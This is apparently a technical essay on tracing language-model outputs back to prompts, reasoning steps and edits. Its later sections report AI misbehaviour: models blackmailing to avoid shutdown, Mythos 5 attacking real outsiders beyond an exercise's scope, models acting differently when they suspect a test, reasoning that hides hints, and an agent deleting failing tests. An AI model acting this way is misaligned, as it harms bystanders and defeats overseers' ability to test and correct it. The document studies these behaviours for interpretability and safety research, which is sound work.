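A deletion curve shows how the output falls as one removes tokens in order of score, highest first. A retention curve shows how the output rises as one restores tokens in the same order, starting from an empty or fully masked input. Good scores should make the deletion curve fall quickly and the retention curve rise quickly.

The same ranking can score well on one curve and badly on the other. Suppose a prompt states a fact twice, and a method ranks one copy first and the other last. Restoring the first copy brings back the answer at once, so the ranking scores well on retention. But the answer survives until the last copy is deleted, so the ranking scores badly on deletion. If the model instead needs both the first-ranked and last-ranked tokens, the ranking scores badly on retention and well on deletion.

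Some versions of the test also hide interactions. If the likelihood of the response recovers after a further deletion, that would be a sign that the tokens interact. *Tracing the Evidence* doesn't let its deletion curve rise, so the curve stays at its lowest value so far and the recovery doesn't show.

A more basic problem is that deletion tests can be circular. A deletion test must replace the missing tokens with something, and so must a method that scores tokens by removing them. If both use the same replacement, the test partly checks whether the method computed what it was designed to compute. In the extreme case, leave-one-out picks the source whose removal does the most damage, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for the test that removes only the top-scoring source. Its success on that test is not evidence that removal was the right experiment.

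The comparison by Trinh and colleagues shows how much the choice of test matters. They ran four methods on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. AttriBoT is a fast approximation of leave-one-out, TracLLM searches long contexts for influential passages, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style scores with a search over stored hidden states. The fourth method was ContextCite. Two of the tests used three data sets, and the third used cybersecurity questions and the top one, two or three passages, so each test had nine settings:

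| Test | Method with the best result |
|---|---|
| Remove the top-scoring source and measure the drop in the response's probability | AttriBoT in 6 of 9 settings, ContextCite in 3 |
| Predict the effects of random deletions | ContextCite in 9 of 9 |
| Check whether the top passages are necessary and sufficient for a correct answer | TracLLM in 7 of 9 |

ContextCite learns its scores from random deletions, and it scores best in every comparison that uses them. AttriBoT lost three comparisons on the first test, all on Llama-3-8B. No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores on that test, so AttriBoT probably lost because it only approximates them.

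Methods that never alter the input can also benefit from circularity. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) runs its tests both with attention weights recomputed on the altered input and with the original attention weights. When the original weights are kept, the test can't expose a method that gives words no credit for directing attention.

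Huang and Chan also found a bias in a test meant to avoid off-distribution inputs. The test sets embeddings to zero at random instead of deleting tokens in order, and each token's score is its chance of being kept. Methods with higher average scores therefore keep more of the text. If two methods rank ten tokens identically but their scores average 0.8 and 0.2, the first keeps eight tokens on average and the second keeps two, so the first looks better at retention. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen to give every method the same average. After this correction, no method was best overall at retention on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

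The correction does not address the choice of replacement. A different replacement can reverse a ranking, so Jia and colleagues treat faithfulness as a property of the model, the explanation method and the replacement together.

Planting a cause avoids much of the circularity, because the experimenter knows the right answer before scoring anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a text to take over the model's response, an attack called prompt injection. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can find a single strong cause in a long context. But an injected instruction is an easy target, because it changes the response drastically and nothing else in the text has the same effect. A cause spread over several sentences would be harder to find.

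Agreement between methods is weaker evidence. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what one can infer from a method's scores, not whether methods agree, although Sarpong and Commey say it makes such disagreement unavoidable. Methods may disagree only because they measure different things, as Shapley values and leave-one-out scores do for a fact stated twice. They may also agree because they share a mistake, such as freezing attention.

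### When the model already knows the answer

A passage in the prompt may state a fact that the model also learned in training. To study this, Trinh and colleagues built contexts for 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each context combined three passages from a collection they fine-tuned the models on with three from a collection they held out. They then compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the four methods and three models.

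They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the fine-tuned model had already learned. Their rule was roughly that if a relevant passage scores low, the model has already learned its content. This was right about half the time, about the same as guessing, with a best result of 52%. So a low score is not a reliable sign of prior knowledge either.

A relevant passage can score zero when the model has already memorized the fact it contains. As in the case where either of two tokens is enough, either the passage or the memory is enough here, but changing the prompt cannot remove the memory. Deleting the passage therefore changes nothing, so its leave-one-out score is 0. Its Shapley value is also 0, because the memory is always present and adding the passage changes nothing, whatever order the tokens are added in.

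The score of zero correctly indicates that deleting the passage doesn't change the answer. But the passage may still support the answer, so a system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check it. The model may also have used the passage, copying the fact from it when it was present and relying on memory only when it was deleted.

Trinh and colleagues go further and argue that a faithful method should rank the passages the same way whether or not the model has learned their content. That is debatable, because if fine-tuning makes a model depend less on a passage, a score that measures dependence ought to fall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from those that support it, and ContextCite is meant to find the causes. Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes text in general, so some of the change in the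 rankings may be unrelated to overlapping knowledge.

One simple check is to ask the model the question without the context. If it still gives the same answer, we can't tell from a low score whether the passage was irrelevant, redundant or used. If the model can no longer answer, but every passage had a low leave-one-out score, the passages probably duplicate one another, and deleting them in groups should show which ones do.

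## Who gets the credit when the model acts on text it wrote itself?

Text that the model has already written can hide the effect of something in the prompt, just as a memorised fact can. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Many current models write pages of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The prompt shapes the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, so context mixes in the text as well as in the hidden states.

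### Direct and total effects

Suppose that a prompt tells a coding agent, "All tests must pass tonight." The agent first writes a plan and then acts. With this sentence in the prompt, it plans to delete the failing tests with probability 0.8, and without the sentence with probability 0.2. If it has written that plan, it deletes the tests with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1, whatever the prompt says. (The numbers are invented.) The probability that it deletes the tests is then

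$$\text{with the sentence: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74, \qquad \text{without it: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

The total effect of the sentence is the change in the outcome when we remove the sentence and let the model write everything again. Here it is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The direct effect is the change when we remove the sentence but keep the text the model has already written. Here it is zero, because the plan remains and the agent still deletes the tests with probability 0.9.

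The leave-one-out scores for the action, computed on the finished transcript, are therefore 0 for the sentence and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the plan. Both scores are correct, but someone who used them to repair the prompt would leave the sentence in.

We can recover the missing credit by also asking what made the plan likely. The sentence raised the plan's probability by 0.6, and the plan raised the action's probability by 0.8. Because the sentence acts only through the plan, its total effect on the action's probability is the product, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A real chain of thought has many steps, and the prompt can affect each of them.

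### Hints that work through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes for each. With $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

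$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

The indirect effect shows what the hint does through the reasoning alone, since the hint is absent from the prompt. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if the hint and the reasoning don't interact.

They studied cases where the model switched to the hinted answer but its reasoning did not mention the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three of their smaller models on all three data sets. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect when black squares marked the suggested answer. Another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, but it caught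 only 31% of the mentions, so some of the reasoning they studied may have mentioned the hint after all.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied where in a model's reasoning a hint takes effect. They took 40 chains of thought in which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first sentence of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Some rise was inevitable, because they had chosen reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, but the gradual pattern suggests that the hint biased many small steps. For instance, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen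 a hint.

### Behavioural counterfactuals

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) measure how changing the prompt shifts a model's predictions at every position in a fixed response. Their models judged whether the author of a real anecdote was in the wrong. Adding the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers found that only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses acknowledged the suggestion.

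To find where the suggestion acts, they trained a small network to edit the hidden states at a middle layer so that the model's predictions on one prompt resemble its predictions on the other. They then scored each position's edit with integrated gradients. Many of the highest scores were at the question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks, punctuation and indentation. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents were among the top 5% of positions.

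These edits are artificial, so Im and colleagues also patched in real hidden states from the run with the other prompt. Patching the question and the filler tokens together closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of predictions in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. This was well above the result for random positions, but more than 80% of the gap remained.

Like the newline in the rhyming couplets, an indent matters because its hidden state carries information from other tokens, here those of the suggestion. In one example, removing the suggestion's influence at an indent made the model more likely to write that flight attendants had shown poor "behavior" rather than poor "service". In free generation, such a shift could change the reasoning that follows, but the method doesn't measure that effect because it keeps the response fixed.

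### Attribution graphs over generated text

We can trace credit from the answer back to the prompt by scoring each piece of generated text against everything before it and then chaining the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call their version CAGE. It works with any attribution method that can score one generated token or sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated item sum to 1. These become the rows of a matrix $A$, and the total influence is

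$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

$A$ holds the direct links, $A^2$ holds the routes through one intermediate item, and so on. The sum is finite because each item depends only on earlier ones.

In the example with the failing tests, suppose 0.75 of the credit for the plan goes to the sentence about tonight and 0.25 to the task description. For the action, 0.9 of the credit goes to the plan and 0.1 to the task description. CAGE gives the sentence 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and the task description 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. A method that counts only direct links from the prompt gives the sentence 0 and the task description 0.1.

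Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with such direct methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they counted how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this measure by 40% on average and did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. On deletion tests, it did better in every comparison, with average gains of 11% to 16%. The arithmetic measure favours methods that spread credit evenly, so the deletion results are better evidence. But the deletion tests measure how likely the model is to produce the original text after deletions, not what it would write instead.

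CAGE resembles attention rollout, with generated text in place of layers, and has some of the same weaknesses. If the sentence about tonight raised the plan's probability by only 0.01 and nothing else raised it, the sentence would still get all the credit. A sentence that discouraged the plan would get none. Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because chaining them made the results unstable. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign, but it explains how the context supports or opposes one fixed response.

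The chaining matters more in long conversations with tools. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline agent that promised a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution pointed to the message just before the promise, which confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. The promise depended on the customer's health reason and an insurance record from much earlier, which the agent had combined in a message of its own. Their method finds the most relevant earlier messages, repeats the search for each one the model wrote, and stops at messages from users or the system.

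Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Following more links finds more sources almost automatically, but a measure that also penalises wrong links improved by 23 to 44 points with the two best attention-based methods. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample of them.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and record how the log probability of every later sentence changes. This takes only one run per sentence, without generating new text. They call the result local because it explains one chain of thought. However, scoring exact wording can mislead, because removing a prompt sentence might only change how the agent phrases its plan, which would look like a large effect on the plan itself.

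### Resampling from a chosen sentence

To learn what the model would have done otherwise, we have to let it write again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a chain of thought just before a sentence $S$, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep $S$. They discard new runs that begin with a sentence similar to $S$. The importance of $S$ is

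$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced by something different}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\right]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Discarding the new runs that contain the same plan changes the estimate of the plan's effect. When the agent rewrites its plan with the sentence about tonight still in the prompt, 80% of the new runs contain the same plan. If those runs are kept, the agent deletes the tests with probability 0.74, so having the plan seems to add only 0.16. Without them, the probability is 0.1 and the plan's effect is 0.8.

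Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems. Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gave calculations the most credit. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. The older method missed the rise because the model had not yet done the conversion.

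They also blocked attention to each sentence and measured the change in later ones, which isolates direct effects. These effects had an average correlation with the resampling scores of only 0.20 over all pairs of sentences, but 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. We would expect this difference if distant sentences mostly affect each other through the text in between, although noise in the samples also lowers the correlation.

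A model may also write a removed idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer appears, then measure the effect of its absence. They applied this to a test scenario in which a model learns that a company will shut it down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

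The second result is partly true by construction, since a chain of thought that never returns to a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail. The first is more surprising, but it concerns the sentences about survival, not the threat of shutdown, because the emails announcing the shutdown were still in the prompt. Measuring the total effect of those emails would require changing them and regenerating everything.

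### Sentences the model would not have written

Instead of resampling, researchers can write a replacement sentence and force it into the reasoning, but the resulting input may be off-distribution. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or the like. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or other runs had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with the same meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The forced sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model's later text didn't reflect them or soon contradicted them.

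Self-correction causes a similar problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupts one step and makes the model continue from there. A model trained to reason tended to correct the error instead of carrying it forward. A small change in the answer could therefore mean either that the step was unimportant or that it was important enough for the model to repair.

Models rarely report such tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that four reasoning models did only slightly better than chance, even after a warning that someone might have edited their reasoning. The models did better at locating an irrelevant inserted step when they knew there was one, succeeding in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of exam questions. They almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step. Small edits to existing sentences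 therefore seem safer than inserted irrelevant ones, though a model could react to an edit without being able to report it.

Resampling avoids inserting sentences the model didn't write, but it can only test what the model is reasonably likely to write. If the model would express doubt at a given point in one run out of a thousand, finding one example takes about a thousand samples.

### Random variation and cost

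Two runs on the same prompt can differ by chance. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains coding agents by replacing one action and comparing the outcomes. In one case, the agent fixed a bug after reading the test file, but failed in a second run where it opened the documentation instead. The method gives full credit to reading the test file, but the paper warns that one such pair of runs doesn't establish what the action caused.

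With 100 runs per prompt, the estimated total effect of 0.48 in the example would have a standard error of about 0.06, so it would be easy to detect. For an effect of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, each prompt would need about 800 runs if the outcome occurs about half the time.

Reusing the same random numbers can remove some of this variation. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), the model adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the highest total. After an edit, it generates again with the same numbers, so the text changes only where the edit has changed the odds enough. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) extends this to existing text by inferring random numbers that could have produced it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) criticises the procedure for always favouring the token the model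 originally chose. The result shows how this particular run would have looked, which may differ from what the model usually does.

Testing one change to a prompt takes 200 runs if we run the model 100 times with the change and 100 times without it. Testing every sentence of the reasoning takes far more. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, one solution needs 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each is as long as the text it replaces. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the amount of computation it requires.

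Resuming an agent's run partway through also requires restoring its files and programs to their state at that point. *MiRL* (2026), a training method for agents that work in a terminal, reruns every earlier command in a fresh copy of the environment and keeps the case only if every command returns output identical to the original. That would rarely work for an agent that had written to real people or used a live website.

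## What can attribution tell an investigator about why a model misbehaved?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity exercises in which models with access to the open internet had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected people and organisations outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

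In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked them because it took them to be part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, by changing the information available to the model.

### Editing the summary

A long task can outgrow the amount of text a model can read at once. The usual solution is compaction: the model replaces its transcript with a summary of the work so far and continues from there. The investigators used the summary as the place to intervene:

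1. They stopped the original transcript just before a key event and had the model summarise it.
2. They edited the summary, adding information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the response to each command.
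4. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

Each edit represents something the model could have discovered earlier. A summary is also much easier to edit consistently than a transcript, where adding one fact might mean changing every later passage that depends on it.

The investigators prepared 16 edits and tried random selections of them. With about four edits on average, Mythos 5's output described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16, the model still continued the attack in every sample. After the investigators added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

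The edited summary still described what the model had done and planned. The experiment therefore measures the effect of learning these facts late in the task, not the total effect of knowing them from the start.

### The same edits, two outputs

We can treat the edits as players and ask how much credit they deserve. Let $v_{\text{say}}(S)$ be the probability that the model calls the attack harmful and out of scope when the summary contains the edits in $S$, and let $v_{\text{do}}(S)$ be the probability that it continues the attack. With $N$ for all 16 edits, the amounts of credit to divide are

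$$v_{\text{say}}(N) - v_{\text{say}}(\emptyset) \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_{\text{do}}(N) - v_{\text{do}}(\emptyset)$$

The facts get a lot of credit for the model's answers but about zero for its attack rate. Since the attack rate stayed the same as the number of edits grew, no individual edit gets credit for changing it either. The text and the model are identical in both calculations, so the credit depends on which output we explain. Someone who scored only the answers would correctly find that these facts affect what the model says, but would be wrong to infer that a better-informed model would have stopped attacking.

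A rate of 100% can hide a small effect, since a model that attacked 89% of the time would still attack in all 25 runs about one time in twenty. The edits may also have contributed to the drop from 100% to 12%. The prohibition was added on top of all 16, so the drop measures what it added to them, not what it would have done alone. If it worked only because the summary also said that the maintainer was real, part of the credit belongs to the combination. The 12% is uncertain too, since 3 attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that such a rule would normally appear in the model's instructions, not in a summary of its work.

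The answers and the actions also come from different inputs. A direct question adds text that draws the model's attention to the maintainer, whereas in the resumed task the model has to raise the matter itself. The models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Part of the gap between what the models say and what they do may therefore arise because the question prompts considerations that the task does not.

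The wording of the question also matters. When asked whether the attack would cause harm, six of the seven models in this experiment often said yes in situations where they went on to attack. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi and colleagues found clear evidence of a gap in just three of them: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

### Causes that are missing from the prompt

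Mythos 5 had shown a similar gap in an earlier incident, which Anthropic analysed in September 2026. The company had run an exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, and the model attacked real systems. Anthropic's researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, added technical signs that the connection was real, and let it continue. The share of continuations in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

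Adding one plain sentence, which said that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, had a much larger effect. The model then never continued the attack by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In AISI's experiment, however, even edits that plainly stated the facts did not stop the attack. The two experiments used different tasks and interrupted the model at different stages, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

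The position of the text may be part of the reason. Anthropic's researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point where they measured its behaviour:

| Model turns after the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

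The first four rows use the same words, but their effect falls by more than half within three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity seems to override the instruction. In AISI's experiment, the edits were in a summary at the start of up to 50 turns, so their effect may have weakened in the same way.

The reminder also shows that no method that scores existing text can credit a missing sentence. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents said which systems were in scope. A sentence saying so would have made a large difference, at least if it had come at the right moment, but removing words and tracing hidden states both divide the credit among the words the model received. To find a missing cause, an investigator has to guess what was missing, add it, and run the model again.

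A summary can change the model's answers even when no one has edited it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers acknowledging that they might was near zero just before the second compaction and about 40% just after it. Investigators should therefore compare the effects of an edited summary with those of the unedited summary, not the original transcript. Anthropic adds that when a run resumes partway through, the model may just be continuing harmful behaviour already in the text.

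### When an edit reveals a test

An edit can also change behaviour by leading the model to infer that it is being tested. For example, if an edit abruptly adds to a summary an emphatic statement that a stranger is a real person who must not come to harm, the model may stop misbehaving because it suspects a test rather than because the stranger could be harmed.

Suppose that a model attacks with probability 0.1 if it suspects a test of its behaviour and 0.9 if it doesn't, whatever else it knows. An edit raises the chance of suspicion from 0.1 to 0.6. (The numbers are invented.) The attack rate is then

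$$\text{before: } 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82, \qquad \text{after: } 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42$$

The edit appears to prevent 40% of attacks, but the same information would prevent none if it reached the model in real use without arousing suspicion.

Suspicion can also make an attack more likely. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may expect no one to get hurt, and the experiment then overstates how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this simulation awareness from evaluation awareness, the suspicion that someone is testing the model's alignment.

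In the summary experiment, they made sure the edits were compatible in every combination, because a summary that contradicts itself is unrealistic and could look doctored. They also left out the results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the conclusions. In a second evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%.

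Evaluation awareness can't easily explain the main result for Mythos 5. If the edits had made the model suspect an alignment test, it would probably have attacked less, and it didn't. In the second evaluation, it mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, yet it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when the investigators asked afterwards. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but the gap suggests that spontaneous mentions are an unreliable measure of suspicion.

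Comparisons with newer models are much less certain. In the second evaluation, Mythos 5 got as far as trying to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none, but the newer models also suspected an alignment test far more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This gives its view some support but doesn't show that training caused the drop in attacks.

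Anthropic's simulated version of the earlier incident has the opposite problem. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real.

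To settle such disputes, researchers would have to measure how suspicion affects behaviour as well as how often it occurs. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools for reading hidden states linked a sense of being tested to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the report offers little on whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

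One could compare runs with and without the cues that reveal the test, though removing a cue may also change the task. Another useful control is a neutral edit of the same length and style as the edit under study. If the neutral edit reduces attacks as much, the content of the original edit is probably not responsible. Keeping only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test is a weaker control, because the model may suspect a test without writing that down.

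### Edits to everyday prompts

The same kind of experiment can explain ordinary mistakes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates it in a pipeline called CHIVE. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Another model reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, generates new responses after each one, and checks how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge model assesses how well the results support the agent's explanation. One investigation costs about one to two dollars.

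In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program. One function in it picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the parameter "max" and then adds the parameter "min", so the result can be larger than "max". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

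Deleting the two names would have broken the program. Renaming them doesn't affect what the program does, so the change in the answer must come from the names. The agent also found that "upper" and "lower" triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the error depends on names that suggest a range, not on the particular tokens "max" and "min". A token score could have pointed to those two words but couldn't have shown that other names suggesting a range cause the same error.

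In another case, the cause lay partly outside the prompt. A model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It also plotted sine waves in response to other MATLAB prompts, but never when the language was R or JavaScript. The word "MATLAB" triggers this behavior, which presumably comes from training.

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no such effect if it moves by at most 15. Thirty responses are enough to detect a 50-point change. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 has a standard error of about 13 points, so a 50-point change is nearly four standard errors and chance alone will rarely produce one, even over 15 edits. An edit that moves the rate by 15 points or less may still have a moderate effect. Karvonen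 and colleagues treat only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because the agent's explanations may be partly wrong or miss important causes.

They then tested whether tools that read hidden states help to predict these outcomes. A predictor model saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

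- **Activation oracles** are models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states.
- **Natural-language autoencoders** describe a hidden state in a passage of text.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break a hidden state into a short list of active features, each with a description.

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either of the two models or with any of three families of predictor. Leaving Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings overnight didn't help. The tools' outputs almost always described both the concept the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated a causal link between the concept and the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. The probes on rhyming couplets had the same limitation, because finding information in a hidden state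 doesn't show that the model uses it.

This result is weak evidence about token attribution, because none of the three tools is a token-attribution method. Karvonen and colleagues excluded any tool that changes the prompt or the hidden states, since it could carry out the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. This rules out leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and activation patching. Relevance propagation and attention rollout only analyse the original run, so they could in principle have been tested, but how well they would have done is unknown. The kinds of tools that were tested had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a particular quirk, so they may be better at finding some causes than others.

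### What models say moved them

Reading the model's reasoning is the easiest way to look for a cause. Anthropic relied on this method in July 2026, when it first reported its incidents and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company withdrew this explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

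In later experiments, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 transcript to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1%. It could evidently recognise the signs, but the context led it to interpret them differently.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, and every invalid argument from every model favoured the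 conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would not all point the same way, which suggests that the stated belief was at least partly a justification for carrying on and so can't independently explain the attack.

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, compared stated reasons with measured causes more systematically. Four models had to decide whether to deploy a system immediately or inspect safety evidence first, and explain their choice. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changed one factor, and recorded whether it now chose to inspect and whether its new explanation mentioned the change:

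| Change | Decisions that switched | New explanations that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| The evidence becomes a named report instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| A problem becomes more likely (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 30% | 92–97% |

The ranges in the first three rows cover the four models. The explanations were mostly accurate about cost and severity, but they often left out the change in presentation, which switched about half to four fifths of the decisions. Sonnet 4.6 also nearly always mentioned the probability, although changing it switched fewer than a third of its decisions. An investigator who trusted the explanations could miss a real cause or pursue one that had little effect.

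Tafveez chose cases where the change had a chance of working, so these percentages don't estimate how often each factor matters. Across all scenarios, the presentation of the evidence made no difference in 74% to 97% of matched cases. Changing the presentation also required rewording the statements about probability and severity, so presentation may not account for the whole effect. A changed number is easier to mention than a changed style of wording, so the omissions don't necessarily mean that models are especially unaware of how the evidence was presented.

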